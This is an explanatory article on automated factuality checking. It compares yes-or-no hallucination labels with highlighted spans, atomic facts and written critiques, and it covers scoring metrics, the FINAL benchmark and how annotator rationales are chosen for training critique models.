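# Natural-language critiques of factual errors compared with yes-or-no hallucination labels

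## What a factuality checker decides and what a yes-or-no answer leaves out

An automated factuality checker is a program that compares a generated text with its source, the material the text is based on, and decides whether the source supports each claim. A claim is a sentence or smaller statement in the text. The text may be a summary of an article, an answer drawn from a set of documents or a description of a photograph. Most checkers return only a binary label, which is yes if the source supports the claim and no if it does not. Some also write a critique that identifies the wrong detail and, ideally, gives the right one.

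In *Unblocking Fine-Grained Evaluation of Detailed Captions*, Gordon, Bitton and colleagues (2025) give the example of a photograph of a motorcyclist in a city street. In one sentence of its machine-written caption, the motorcycle is parked at the side of the road while its rider does a wheelie in the middle of the street. A checker that outputs only labels returns "incorrect" for this sentence. VNLI-Critique, which they trained to judge caption sentences and write critiques, points out that the motorcycle is in the middle of the street, not parked at the roadside.

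An editor who gets only the label knows that something in the sentence is false, but not what. The sentence makes roughly three assertions (the motorcycle is parked at the roadside, the rider is doing a wheelie, and the stunt is happening mid-street), and any one or combination of them could be false, which makes seven possibilities. The contradiction between "parked" and "wheelie" rules out only the case in which the mid-street location alone is false. Deleting the wheelie would produce a coherent but false caption about a parked motorcycle. The critique identifies which of the two contradictory claims to change and supplies the replacement.

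### Checking against a source and checking against the world

The caption came from a vision-language model (VLM), which takes an image and a written instruction and produces text. Such models typically join a visual encoder, which turns the image into numerical vectors, to a large language model, which processes those vectors alongside the words of the instruction. When asked to describe a photograph in detail, a VLM writes a fluent paragraph that sometimes includes things that are not in the photograph. Researchers call such content a hallucination, meaning that the source contradicts it or does not support it. Surveys often separate these two kinds. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025) uses "intrinsic" for output that contradicts the source and "extrinsic" for additions that nobody can verify against it, and notes that extrinsic additions may well be true.

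A hallucination in this sense can be true. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) therefore distinguishes faithfulness, which is agreement with the source, from factuality, which is agreement with what is known about the world. In an example from *The Map of Misbelief* (2025), the source gives 2001 as the year Google was founded and a model answers 1998. The model's answer is correct but unfaithful to the source.

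Most checkers measure faithfulness, even when their names suggest otherwise. *TRUE* (2022), a benchmark that pools existing collections of human-checked text, explains that judging whether a statement is true in the real world depends on what the judge knows and believes, while checking whether it agrees with a given passage is a much better-defined task. Measuring faithfulness does produce some odd verdicts in edge cases. Gordon and colleagues contrast "The cat is on the mat", which nobody can judge without the image, with "A cat is a mammal", which needs no image. Their annotators recorded which kind each caption sentence was, but VNLI-Critique does not use this information. Gordon and colleagues suggest that a future system could send the second kind to a checker with general knowledge.

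### Three relations, two answers

Behind the binary label lies an older three-way classification from research on natural language inference, the task of deciding what follows from a text. Xie, Lai and colleagues (2019), in *Visual Entailment*, carried it over to images. The image is the premise and the sentence is the hypothesis. The relation is entailment if the image contains enough evidence to conclude that the sentence is true, and contradiction if it contains enough evidence to conclude that the sentence is false. Everything else is neutral: the image does not settle the matter. In symbols, for an image $i$ and a sentence $h$,

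- entailment: $i \models h$
- contradiction: $i \models \neg h$
- neutral: $i \not\models h$ and $i \not\models \neg h$

*VEglue* (2024) illustrates entailment, contradiction and neutrality with pictures of children. A picture of a girl and a boy entails a sentence that mentions a girl and a boy. A picture of a boy alone contradicts that sentence. The first picture is neutral toward a sentence that says the two children are waiting for their father, because it doesn't show what they are waiting for.

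A binary checker merges contradiction and neutral into one label. *FactCG* (Lei, Li and colleagues, 2025) defines this as a function that maps entailment to "grounded" and both contradiction and neutral to "ungrounded". *MiniCheck* (2024), which trains small models to check claims against documents, merges the two in its training labels, explaining that contradictions are rare in its benchmark. Gordon and colleagues had annotators choose between entailment, neutral, contradiction and "nothing to assess" (for filler), then counted a sentence as non-entailed when a majority picked either neutral or contradiction.

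Merging contradicted and neutral details under "incorrect" is harmless if the only plan is to discard bad sentences, but it matters more if an editor wants to repair them. A contradicted detail usually has a correct counterpart in the source, so the editor can swap one for the other, as with the motorcycle. A neutral detail has no counterpart, so if the caption had added that the rider was practising for a show, the sensible edit would be to delete the remark or look for evidence elsewhere. An editor who sees only the label "incorrect" can't tell which kind of detail needs fixing.

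A yes-or-no label loses more information when a claim has several parts. Eliav, Cattan and colleagues (2025), in *CLATTER*, state the usual rule that a claim counts as supported only if the source entails every fact in it. A sentence with one wrong detail and five correct ones therefore gets the same "no" as a sentence that is entirely wrong. *TRUE* had to discard even more detail to put its collections into a common format. One collection rated summaries from 1 to 5, and *TRUE* labeled a summary consistent only if every expert had given it a 5, so a summary with a single 4 got the same label as a fabricated one.

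### How a binary checker works

The working parts are few. Lei and colleagues start from a plain test: a claim $c$ is grounded in a document $doc$ if an ordinary reader would agree that "According to doc, c is true". Their model takes the pair and returns a confidence score

$$\mathcal{M}(doc, c) \in [0, 1],$$

and a threshold $\theta$ turns the score into a verdict: grounded if the score reaches $\theta$, ungrounded if it falls short. In one version of the model the score comes from the two words "Yes" and "No". The model computes a raw number for each as its next word, and a function called softmax converts the pair into probabilities,

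$$p(\text{yes}) = \frac{e^{a}}{e^{a} + e^{b}},$$

where $a$ is the raw number for "Yes" and $b$ the one for "No". With $a = 1$ and $b = 3$ the probability of "Yes" is about 0.12, and at a threshold of 0.5 the checker rejects the claim. Long documents need one more step. Lei and colleagues cut them into chunks of a few hundred words, score the claim against each chunk and keep the highest score, on the assumption that one supporting passage is enough.

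Checking a caption against an image works in much the same way. VNLI-Critique receives the image, the sentence to check, the caption text before it, and a question about whether the sentence aligns with the image. The earlier text is needed because a sentence beginning "It is red" can't be checked without knowing what "it" is. The model answers "Yes" or "No", and softmax again supplies a score.

Commercial services expose the score and threshold behind a decision. For example, *GuardrailContextualGroundingFilter* in Amazon Bedrock returns a score between 0 and 1, the threshold in force and an action, either "BLOCKED" or "NONE".

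### Why the binary label became standard

The most obvious reason to have a checker answer only yes or no is cost. In one set of machine-written biographies described in *MiniCheck*, each biography is only 110 to 150 words long but contains 26 to 41 separate facts. Checking every fact against five documents takes 130 to 205 calls to the checker per biography. At that volume, the cost depends heavily on whether each call produces one word or a paragraph, and on whether it needs a large model. The best-performing model in *MiniCheck* has 770 million parameters and cost about one four-hundredth as much to run as GPT-4 did in 2024.

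Yes-or-no labels are also easy to score, because anyone can see at a glance whether two annotators agree. With written critiques, someone has to read both to see that "the 16 is on the front" and "wrong position of the number" make the same point. The simplicity of binary labels let *TRUE* combine 11 datasets from summarization, dialogue, fact verification and paraphrasing, whose annotation schemes otherwise had little in common. *TRUE* gave two other reasons for using them. They suit the practical task of filtering out bad text, and text generators in 2022 were still "at early stages" of factual consistency, making too many errors for finer distinctions to be useful. As a parallel, it cited machine translation, where detailed error annotation became useful only after years of improvement had made coarse ratings insufficient. The second reason weakens as generators improve.

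Developers can combine the scores for individual claims into a score for the whole text with simple arithmetic, and can choose the formula that suits them, but nobody has an equally simple way to combine written critiques. *HalluScan* (2026) averages the entailment probabilities of all the claims in a response and subtracts the result from one. Oukelmoun and Semmar (2026), in *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection*, prefer an asymmetric rule under which one confidently contradicted claim flags the whole response.

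### Scoring a checker

A few metrics recur throughout this literature, and one invented example can illustrate them all. Suppose a checker scores ten caption sentences, of which human annotators have judged six correct and four wrong. It gives the correct ones 0.95, 0.90, 0.80, 0.70, 0.45 and 0.40, and the wrong ones 0.65, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10. If it flags every sentence that scores below 0.5, it flags five, and three of those are wrong.

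Precision is the share of flags that are right, here 3/5, or 0.60. The other two flags are false flags, meaning correct claims that the checker marks as wrong. Recall is the share of real errors that the checker catches, here 3/4, or 0.75. The F1 score combines the two as $2PR/(P+R)$, which gives 0.67 here and is low if either one is low.

Macro-F1 averages this score with the score for finding correct sentences instead of errors (0.73 here), which gives 0.70. The averaging keeps a checker from scoring well by giving every sentence the same answer. A checker that passed all ten sentences would be right about six of them, for 60% accuracy, but it would catch no errors and its macro-F1 would be 0.38.

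ROC-AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, doesn't depend on a single threshold. The curve plots the share of errors caught against the share of correct sentences falsely flagged at every threshold. *Schroedinger's Threshold* (Opitz, 2024) explains that the area under this curve is the probability that the checker scores a random correct sentence and a random erroneous one in the right order. In the example, the checker correctly orders 22 of the 6 × 4 = 24 such pairs, so its ROC-AUC is 0.92, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing.

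| Threshold | Sentences flagged | Precision | Recall | Macro-F1 | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 3 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| 0.50 | 5 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.92 |
| 0.67 | 6 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.92 |

The scores are identical in all three rows, and only the threshold changes. Opitz objects to using ROC-AUC as the only measure for this reason. Anyone who deploys a checker has to pick a threshold, and a stricter one blocks more false text but also more good text. A high ROC-AUC doesn't guarantee that a good threshold will be easy to find on new data.

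Rank correlation applies when the checker's job is to compare whole systems. Say that people rank four captioning models A, B, C, D from most to least accurate, and the checker ranks them A, C, B, D. Spearman's correlation squares the difference in rank for each model, adds up the squares (2 here) and computes

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \sum d^2}{n(n^2 - 1)} = 1 - \frac{12}{60} = 0.8.$$

The measure is 1 when the rankings are identical and −1 when they are reversed. A checker can score very well on it while misjudging many individual sentences, if its mistakes affect all the models about equally.

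None of these metrics depends on the checker's reasons. A checker that rejected the motorcycle sentence because it failed to find a wheelie in the photograph would still get full credit.

### What a critique might be good for

*FaithLens* (Si, Wang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the two kinds of checker by what they estimate. A binary checker estimates $P(y \mid doc, c)$, the probability of a verdict $y$ given the document and the claim. A checker that explains itself estimates $P(e, y \mid doc, c)$, the probability of an explanation $e$ and a verdict together. Generating the explanation takes extra time and computing power for every flagged claim. Critics (the models that write critiques) could justify this by improving verdicts, corrections or people's checking, but success at one of these is weak evidence of success at the others.

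Having to give a reason may make a model's yes-or-no verdicts more accurate. Researchers can test this directly by using the metrics above to compare a model that explains its verdicts with the same model restricted to labels. The order matters, because an explanation written after the verdict can't change it.

For corrections, the critique goes to a reviser, a model that rewrites the faulty claim. A test of whether the critique helps should compare this reviser with one told only that the sentence is wrong, because a capable model with access to the source may find the error unaided. Microsoft's *Groundedness detection*, a service for checking text against documents, can skip the critique and return corrected text directly. For example, if the source names a patient as Jane and the summary says Kevin, it changes the name to Jane.

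The same service offers explanations as a separate, slower mode. Microsoft recommends the fast binary mode for live applications and the explaining mode for development and debugging, when a person wants to know why the system flagged something. Human checking is perhaps the most natural use for a critique, because a critique is a claim that a person can check. Anyone looking at the photograph can quickly see whether the motorcycle is in the middle of the street, but someone given only a score of 0.12 wouldn't know what to look for. However, a fluent and specific critique may persuade people even when it is wrong, and a reader who trusts it will then "correct" a sentence that had no error.

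## Labels, highlighted spans, atomic facts and written descriptions

Several other ways of recording an error fall between a bare "no" and a written critique. *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* (Peisakhovsky, Gekhman et al., 2025) compares several of them on one short news item. In the source, Philips sells more than 250,000 units on Amazon and attracts the authorities' attention. The police investigate for a month and conclude that Philips can continue operating without restrictions. In the summary, Amazon has a record number of sales, undergoes a month-long investigation and is ordered by the police to stop operating.

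The summary contains three errors. The source mentions no record, the company under investigation was Philips, and the police let it carry on. The month is correct.

| Form | What an annotator or checker records | Example for the Philips summary |
|---|---|---|
| Whole-text label | One yes or no for the entire text | "Unsupported" |
| Sentence label | One yes or no per sentence | "Unsupported" (there is only one sentence) |
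| Error type | One or more categories from a fixed list | "Wrong noun phrase", "wrong verb" |
| Entity | The names, numbers or dates that are wrong | "Amazon" |
| Span | Any stretch of words that is wrong | "record number of sales" |
| Atomic fact | A yes or no for each short statement split off from the text | "The police ordered Amazon to cease operations": no |
| Question-answer pair | A yes or no for each question that the text answers | "Who was investigated? Amazon": no |
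| Free-text description | A sentence saying what is wrong | "The police investigated Philips, not Amazon" |

### Labels and error types

The whole-text label would be the same if "record" were the summary's only mistake. This loss of information is common, since about 45% of the summaries in FINAL, Peisakhovsky and colleagues' benchmark, contain more than one error. Sentence labels narrow the search for errors in a long text but add no information in this example.

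Large units also make a checker look better at locating errors than it is, because a long sentence is likely to contain the error by chance. *MedHal-Loc* (2026), a benchmark of medical answers with planted errors, corrects for this by comparing each method with random choice. One method picked a unit containing the error 81.4% of the time, but guessing would have done so about 69% of the time. A method that worked clause by clause was better at locating errors because it scored 62.0% where guessing would have scored about 42%.

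Error types describe the kind of mistake rather than its location. Chan, Zeng and Ji (2023), in *Interpretable Automatic Fine-grained Inconsistency Detection in Text Summarization*, use four types, based on whether an error is intrinsic (here, misrepresenting something in the source) or extrinsic, and whether it affects a noun phrase or a predicate (a main verb or adverb). Their model returns a vector $\mathbf{y} \in \{0,1\}^4$ with a 1 for each type present.

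In the Philips summary, "Amazon" is an intrinsic noun-phrase error because Amazon appears in the source in another role, and "record" is an extrinsic one. The order to cease operations is harder to classify because it could be a garbled version of the permission to continue (intrinsic) or an invented order (extrinsic). The vector also doesn't show how many errors of each type a summary contains. If the summary had put the army in place of the police, it would have a second extrinsic noun-phrase error but the same vector. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that their model doesn't show which words of the summary are wrong.

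A more detailed scheme can come close to a critique. Raha, Choudhary and colleagues (2023), in *Neural models for Factual Inconsistency Classification with Explanations*, built FICLE, a dataset of 8,055 claims, each paired with a sentence that contradicts it. Annotators split the faulty statement into subject, relation and target, marked which of the three was wrong, and marked the conflicting words in the other sentence. They also chose one of five types:

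- simple opposites, such as pass and fail
- gradable opposites, such as hot and cold
- taxonomic relations, such as red and blue, or giraffe and animal
- negation
- set-based errors, where the claim names something missing from a list

For the claim that *The Invention of Lying* is only a book, the FICLE annotation marks "only a book" as the error, points to the words in the evidence that describe a 2009 film, and gives the error type as taxonomic. An editor could repair the claim from that annotation alone. The same scheme would handle "Amazon" well, with "Philips" as the conflicting span. It would fit "record" poorly, because Raha and colleagues used only claims that the evidence refutes, and the Philips source neither mentions a record nor conflicts with one.

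### Where a highlight begins and ends

Highlighting entities catches "Amazon" but misses the other two errors, since neither "record" nor "cease" is a name, number or date. Spans can cover any words, but someone has to decide where each one starts and stops. For the sales error, Peisakhovsky and colleagues list three defensible choices: "record number of sales", "record number" and "record".

The choice affects scores. Suppose the reference highlight is the four-word phrase and a checker marks only "record". The checker has found the error exactly, yet its word-level precision is 1, its recall is 1/4 and its F1 is 0.4. Another common measure, intersection over union (IoU), is the number of words in both highlights divided by the number in either, which here is 0.25.

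A highlight can also mislead. Marking "ordered by the police to cease operations" might suggest that some other authority gave the order. Even when the highlight is correct, as with "Amazon", the editor still has to find out which company belongs there.

Annotators disagree a great deal about which spans to mark. *Vroom-Vroom at SHROOM-Visions* (2026) describes a dataset of answers about images in which 80–86% of the characters marked as hallucinated were marked by only one of three annotators. Some of that disagreement is about whether there is an error at all, for example when a model correctly infers where a photograph was taken but nothing in the picture states the location. In *UCSC at SemEval-2025 Task 3* (2025), a team competing in a span-labeling contest relabeled the English validation set by hand. Their labels had an average IoU of 0.43 with the official ones, while their best automatic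 system reached 0.57. The team lacked the exact reference texts, which probably explains part of the gap.

*SHAM-Bench* (Huang and Lane, 2026) pooled 6,461 examples from six datasets with human-marked spans and tested GPT-5-mini on them. The model's span F1 was only about 0.50, but its highlights at least partly overlapped 74.9% of the 10,066 human spans, so many of its apparent failures were disagreements about boundaries. The overlap measure is lenient, though, because a long highlight can overlap an error by chance.

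Careful procedures help annotators agree on spans. For *HalluTruthQA-4K* (2026), a set of Arabic questions and answers, subject experts marked spans and trained reviewers then checked them. The experts' and reviewers' spans had an IoU of 0.83, though reviewing an existing span is easier than marking one from scratch. In *DetailVerifyBench*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked annotators to correct image captions with as few changes as possible. A program then marked the changed words, so annotators did not have to choose the spans themselves.

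### Why a failed atomic fact is hard to read

An atomic fact is a short, self-contained statement that is meant to contain one piece of information. The FActScore method has a language model split a text into such statements and then checks each one. But the statements usually contain more than one piece of information.

The atomic fact "The police ordered Amazon to cease operations" fails, but the label doesn't show whether the authority, the company or the action is wrong. Both the company and the action are wrong, so an editor who replaces "Amazon" with "Philips" and runs the check again gets another "no", with no sign that one of the two errors is fixed. "Amazon was investigated" fails because of the same wrong company, so the number of failed facts isn't the number of errors.

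Question-answer pairs can have the same problem. In one example from Peisakhovsky and colleagues, the question is when someone was investigated and the answer is "Following Amazon's record number of sales". That answer combines a time, a company and a claim about a record.

Cattan, Roit and colleagues (2024), in *Localizing Factual Inconsistencies in Attributable Text Generation*, offer a stricter version, which is probably the best case for structured records. They borrow from a branch of formal semantics that treats a sentence as an event plus separate statements about it. "Mary bought a book yesterday" becomes

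$$\exists e\,\big(\text{Buying}(e) \land \text{Agent}(e, \text{Mary}) \land \text{Theme}(e, \text{Book}) \land \text{Time}(e, \text{Yesterday})\big).$$

Each statement about the event becomes one question with one answer, and "someone" or "something" replaces everyone and everything else. For the Philips summary, this would give pairs such as "How long did someone investigate something? A month", which passes, and "What did someone order something to do? Cease operations", which fails. The second pair doesn't mention the company, so its failure indicates that the error is in the order itself.

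The finer split changes scores considerably. In one of Cattan and colleagues' examples, a news summary says a man died of measles, but the source left the cause of death open. Their method marks 7 of 12 pairs as supported, while FActScore marks only 1 of 5 facts as supported, because nearly every fact mixes something true with something false. The finer method still doesn't count errors, because the summary also misstates what the post-mortem failed to establish, and that single mistake makes several pairs fail.

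### Written descriptions and the matching problem

FINAL records each error as a sentence instead of using fixed units. The Philips summary has three such sentences. One states that the source mentions 250,000 units but no record, another corrects Amazon to Philips, and the third contrasts the order to close with the permission to continue. A sentence can also express errors that no single highlight captures. For example, another summary gives both Neil Armstrong's and Buzz Aldrin's ages as 39, but only Armstrong's is wrong. An annotator could highlight "both" or "39", but neither highlight would make the problem clear.

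The price of this freedom is that scoring can't rely on comparing words: "Philips, not Amazon, was investigated" and "The summary names the wrong company" describe the same error and have no words in common. FINAL has a language model decide which descriptions match:

1. The model being tested reads the source and the summary and lists each error it finds as a separate description.
2. GPT-4o, acting as judge, receives the summary, this list and a reference list of errors that human annotators have approved. It doesn't receive the source.
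3. For each description, the judge looks for a reference description that identifies the same fact in the summary as wrong. Wording doesn't matter, but a description too vague to identify one fact gets no match. Each description can match at most one reference error.
4. Recall is the share of reference errors that found a match. Precision is the number of different reference errors matched, divided by the number of descriptions listed, so repeating a correct description lowers it.

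In one example, a summary describes police clashing with squatters at a gold mine in the north of Peru. The reference list contains three details missing from the source: Peru, gold and the north. A model lists the north, the gold and a complaint that the summary leaves out the casualties. The judge matches the first two and rejects the third, so precision and recall are both 2/3.

To validate the judge, Peisakhovsky and colleagues had people do the same matching on four models' outputs for 140 development examples. The judge had a precision of 0.95 and a recall of 0.92 against the human matches, which is good evidence that GPT-4o applies the matching rule as people do.

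The matching rule is lenient, because two descriptions match if they reject the same fact "regardless of why". A critique claiming that the police had really investigated Sony would match the reference description about Amazon. The judge never sees the source, so it couldn't check the claim about Sony against it. FINAL's scores therefore measure whether a model finds the errors, not whether it explains them correctly.

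### What FINAL found

The test set has 1,265 examples, drawn from an older collection of human explanations that Peisakhovsky and colleagues corrected and extended. They tested four large models. In the table, "with reasoning" means the prompt told the model to think step by step before listing errors. "Classify first" means the model first gave a yes-or-no verdict and listed errors only if it judged the summary inconsistent.

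| Model | F1 without reasoning | F1 with reasoning | Recall with reasoning | F1, classify first | Recall, classify first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.47 | 0.59 | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.41 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.40 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.51 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.39 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.38 |

Reasoning helped every model, Claude most of all. Without reasoning, Claude listed few errors but was usually right about them (precision 0.78, recall 0.26). Reasoning more than doubled the number of errors it found but lowered its precision somewhat.

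Classifying a summary before listing its errors lowered recall for every model. If a model wrongly labels a summary "consistent", the process ends and none of its errors are reported, and the models were conservative about answering "inconsistent" when asked only for a verdict. Peisakhovsky and colleagues also tried the reverse, asking for a list of errors first and labeling the summary inconsistent if the list wasn't empty. This gave better yes-or-no labels than asking for the label directly.

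Even perfect labels wouldn't have helped much, because most of the difficulty was in finding the individual errors. When the researchers replaced the first step with the true answers, Claude's F1 rose only from 0.67 to 0.71. Its precision improved because it was no longer given error-free summaries, where anything it flagged would be a false alarm, but its recall stayed at 0.67.

The researchers also read samples of the models' mistakes and found that the errors models missed were most often true statements that the source didn't support. For example, a source describes a Japanese probe landing on an asteroid, and the summary adds, correctly, that the asteroid was Ryugu. In a sample of 150 errors that GPT-4o missed, 102 were of this kind. To test whether the models' own knowledge caused these misses, annotators replaced the true additions with similar false ones, such as a different British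 city for London. The altered errors were no better supported than the originals, but 88.1% of them were caught. The models were apparently checking these details against their own knowledge, although the task was to check them against the source.

False flags had two main causes. Sometimes a model missed an easy inference, such as that "a Japanese spacecraft" and "the Hayabusa2 probe" were the same thing. Other times it flagged an omission, even though prompts told it to look only at what the summary contained. For example, a summary of the asteroid story is incomplete, but not wrong, if it doesn't mention that the landing was a major achievement.

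### Results with newer models

These four models date from 2024. When Peisakhovsky and colleagues published the paper at a conference in July 2026, they reported the same models and best score. The closest evidence on newer models comes from benchmarks that use spans.

Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents*, planted errors in encyclopedia passages and answers to factual questions, then asked 14 models to detect, locate and correct them. The models had to rely on their own knowledge instead of a source, so true but unsupported additions, a major problem in FINAL, don't arise. As in FINAL, a language model did the matching. The detection score gives half credit for answering "uncertain". On the English texts, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored about 85% on detection, judged about 77% of samples correctly outright, and had a span F1 of 0.73. GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash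 both scored about 71% on detection, but GPT-5.4 gave the right correction for 64% of the errors it located, while DeepSeek did so for only 44%.

Long image captions are much harder. Wang and colleagues asked models to mark the wrong words in captions that averaged about 200 words. On real errors made by Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3.5-397B had the best F1, 0.13, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.12. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.66 on errors that the researchers had planted in corrected captions. Arbitrary boundaries can't explain a gap that large, because both kinds of error were scored the same way. Planted errors are evidently much easier to find, so the high scores in Qiu and colleagues' benchmark should be treated with caution too.

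### What structured records do better

Fixed categories make errors easy to count. Wang and colleagues sorted caption errors into ten types and found that mistakes about spatial relations were the most common in film frames and posters, while misread text was the most common in screenshots and charts. A developer can act on these findings, but getting them from written critiques would require someone to sort the critiques first.

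Structured records can also produce a score for ranking texts. Cattan and colleagues score each text by the share of its question-answer pairs that are supported. They showed people 37 pairs of news summaries and asked which summary in each pair was more faithful to its source. The difference in scores had a rank correlation of 0.73 with people's preferences, compared with 0.11 for a score based on highlighted words. A sample of 16 pairs of biographies was too small to distinguish their method from the alternatives.

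Annotators also agree more when labeling question-answer pairs than when highlighting words. On the news summaries, Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and is 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.72 for the pairs, compared with 0.35 for earlier annotators who highlighted words in the same collection. Working through every pair also makes errors harder to overlook. Cattan and colleagues' annotators found unsupported pairs in ten summaries that the earlier annotators had marked as error-free, and inspection confirmed errors in at least seven. An ordinary binary checker can also process the pairs one at a time, without a second model to match descriptions. GPT-4o's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on supported and unsupported pairs) was between 76% and 82%.

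FINAL provides only weak evidence that free text is better for finding errors. Peisakhovsky and colleagues built a competing pipeline that split each summary into atomic facts, checked every fact and merged duplicates. Its average F1 was 0.55, compared with 0.60 for models that reasoned freely. Most of the difference came from Gemini 1.5 Pro, which did badly with the pipeline. GPT-4o and Llama each did about equally well with both methods. The clearer advantage of a written description is that it can specify what is wrong and what should replace it.

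An annotation can include both a highlighted span and a written description. When Peisakhovsky and colleagues used GPT-4o to search for errors that earlier annotators had missed, they asked it for the shortest unsupported phrase and a description of the error. One example in their prompt pairs the phrase "£1m" with a note that, according to the source, the campaign needed another £750,000. A program can locate and count such phrases, and an editor can use the notes to correct the errors.

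## How human rationales are collected and which one is kept

Models learn to write critiques from people's explanations of why they judged a claim wrong. Flaws in these explanations can carry over to the model, so it matters who writes them, whether anyone checks them, and which one researchers keep when several annotators reject the same claim in different words.

### The DOCCI-Critique protocol

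To build the DOCCI-Critique benchmark, Gordon and colleagues had 14 vision-language models each describe the same 100 photographs in detail. The photographs came from DOCCI, a collection of high-resolution images with long descriptions written by people. The benchmark consists of the models' 1,400 paragraphs, which contain 10,216 sentences.

Five people judged each sentence independently, which makes about 51,000 judgments in all. Gordon and colleagues recruited them through Prolific, a website for hiring research participants, and paid them $20 an hour. Each annotator saw the photograph and the whole paragraph, with one sentence highlighted, and answered up to three questions:

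1. Does the sentence make a claim about the image?
2. Is its relation to the image entailment, neutral or contradiction, or is there nothing to assess?
3. If the answer was neutral or contradiction, what is the reason?

In one example, a caption describes a toy pig with black hooves on its front and back feet. The annotator chose "contradiction" and wrote that the back hooves are pink and the front ones aren't visible.

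The majority vote counts neutral and contradiction together, so two votes for contradiction and one for neutral outweigh two for entailment, although only two people thought the image contradicted the sentence. All three people who voted neutral or contradiction leave a rationale, but their rationales may differ in kind. Two might say what the image shows instead, while the third says only that the image doesn't show whether the sentence is true.

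Most of the rationales describe the mistakes of weaker captioning models. MiniGPT-4 got about 52% of its sentences wrong, or roughly 290, while GPT-4o got about 3% wrong, or roughly 20.

To train VNLI-Critique, Gordon and colleagues collected a set of captions separate from DOCCI-Critique. They generated the captions with more than 70 versions of PaliGemma-2, a Google vision-language model, tuned in different ways so that the captions would vary in style and contain many kinds of error. Annotators then followed the same protocol. For each sentence that the majority rejected, VNLI-Critique was trained to produce the longest rationale. Gordon and colleagues say when describing the training that the two sets are distinct, but in discussing the work's limitations they describe the model as trained on DOCCI-Critique.

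### Testing the longest-rationale rule

Cen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight*, judge critiques by three qualities, which are useful for testing this rule:

- **Accuracy:** the errors it names are really there, and it describes them correctly.
- **Completeness:** it names every error in the claim.
- **Constructiveness:** it gives the correct content as well as saying what is wrong.

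Accuracy and completeness correspond to precision and recall, counted over the errors in a single claim. A rationale that mentioned only one of the two errors, the color of the pig's back hooves, would have a precision of 1 and a recall of 1/2.

One sentence in DOCCI-Critique says that eight flamingos are lined up in a photograph. All five annotators objected:

| What the annotator wrote, in substance | Length in words | Number given |
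|---|---|---|
| The count of eight is wrong, and at least ten are visible | 13 | At least ten |
| The number is wrong, and there seem to be more | 10 | None |
| There are 11 in the image | 7 | 11 |
| Eleven are lined up, not eight | 7 | 11 |
| The annotator sees eleven, not eight | 6 | 11 |

Under the longest-rationale rule, the training target would be "at least ten". The three shortest rationales give a count of eleven, and only the two longest don't. This sentence belongs to the benchmark, so VNLI-Critique did not train on it, but its training targets were produced with the same protocol and rule.

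The longest rationale is complete, and it is accurate because eleven is at least ten, but it is less constructive than the shorter ones. An editor who followed it would write "at least ten flamingos", which is true but vaguer than necessary. A critic trained on many such targets might learn to hedge about things it could count.

Length is a better guide to which rationale to keep when a claim contains several errors. The annotator who noticed both problems with the pig's hooves needed two sentences to describe them, while someone who noticed only one could have stopped after the first sentence. Annotators who give the correct detail also tend to write more than those who just say "wrong color", which is another sensible reason to prefer a longer rationale.

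However, people also write long rationales because they are unsure or because they mention what the caption got right. Another sentence in the benchmark describes a mural with the colors of the French flag and a checkered flag. Three annotators pointed out that there is no checkered flag. The longest of their rationales first confirms that the mural contains blue, white and red, then reports the same error as the other two, so its extra length doesn't make it more complete or more constructive.

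A rationale's length does not indicate its accuracy. The label is a majority vote of five annotators, which gives some protection against careless ones. If each were right 80% of the time and they erred independently, the majority would be right about 94% of the time. But each rationale has only one author, and an annotator can vote correctly and still give a wrong reason, such as claiming there are fourteen flamingos. If that rationale were the longest, it would become the training target even if the other four annotators had counted eleven.

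Gordon and colleagues suggest merging the rationales into one comprehensive and concise explanation. This would help most when different annotators notice different errors. For the flamingos, the merged explanation could both reject "eight" and give the count of eleven. But if one annotator alleges an error that isn't there, a merged explanation that keeps every point will include it. When rationales conflict, someone has to take a vote or look at the image again.

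### Having people judge the reasons

Annotators can also vote on rationales, as they do on labels. In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) tried this on 500 sentence pairs from a natural language inference dataset. They chose pairs that earlier annotators had disagreed on, because they wanted to separate mistakes from reasonable differences of interpretation.

In the first round, four annotators gave each pair one or more labels and wrote a one-sentence explanation for each label they chose. This produced 1,933 explanations. At least a month later, the same four annotators saw all the explanations without names, including their own, and judged whether each one made sense for its label. This gave 7,732 judgments.

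Annotators approved 88.6% of their own explanations, and at least two of their three peers approved 82.8%. Agreement on the labels, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (which has the same scale as kappa), was 0.35 at first. It rose to 0.50 after Weber-Genzel and colleagues removed the explanations that their own writers had rejected, and to 0.69 when they instead kept only those that peers approved. Some of the rise to 0.69 is automatic, because removing whatever the peers reject leaves the labels on which they agree.

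Even so, the second round caught real mistakes. In one premise, Jesuits in Asia made little effort to convert the local people, while in the hypothesis they helped to convert them. An annotator had labeled this entailment and given an unrelated explanation about a speaker who doesn't understand. All four annotators rejected it, including the one who had written it.

Peer approval does not guarantee that an explanation is correct. In another pair, the premise says that newspaper inserts might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents each, and the hypothesis says they can cost as much as $5. One annotator called this a contradiction because the text says 5 or 6 cents, not $5. The explanation is mistaken because the premise gives only a minimum price, although it resembles a good critique in identifying a supposedly wrong detail and supplying a replacement. The annotator withdrew it in the second round,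 but two of the three peers approved it.

Each annotator spent about 26 hours writing explanations in the first round and 15 hours checking them in the second. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) uses the repeated judgments to separate the difficulty of an item from lasting differences between annotators. *EVADE* (2025) has language models, instead of people, write and validate the explanations.

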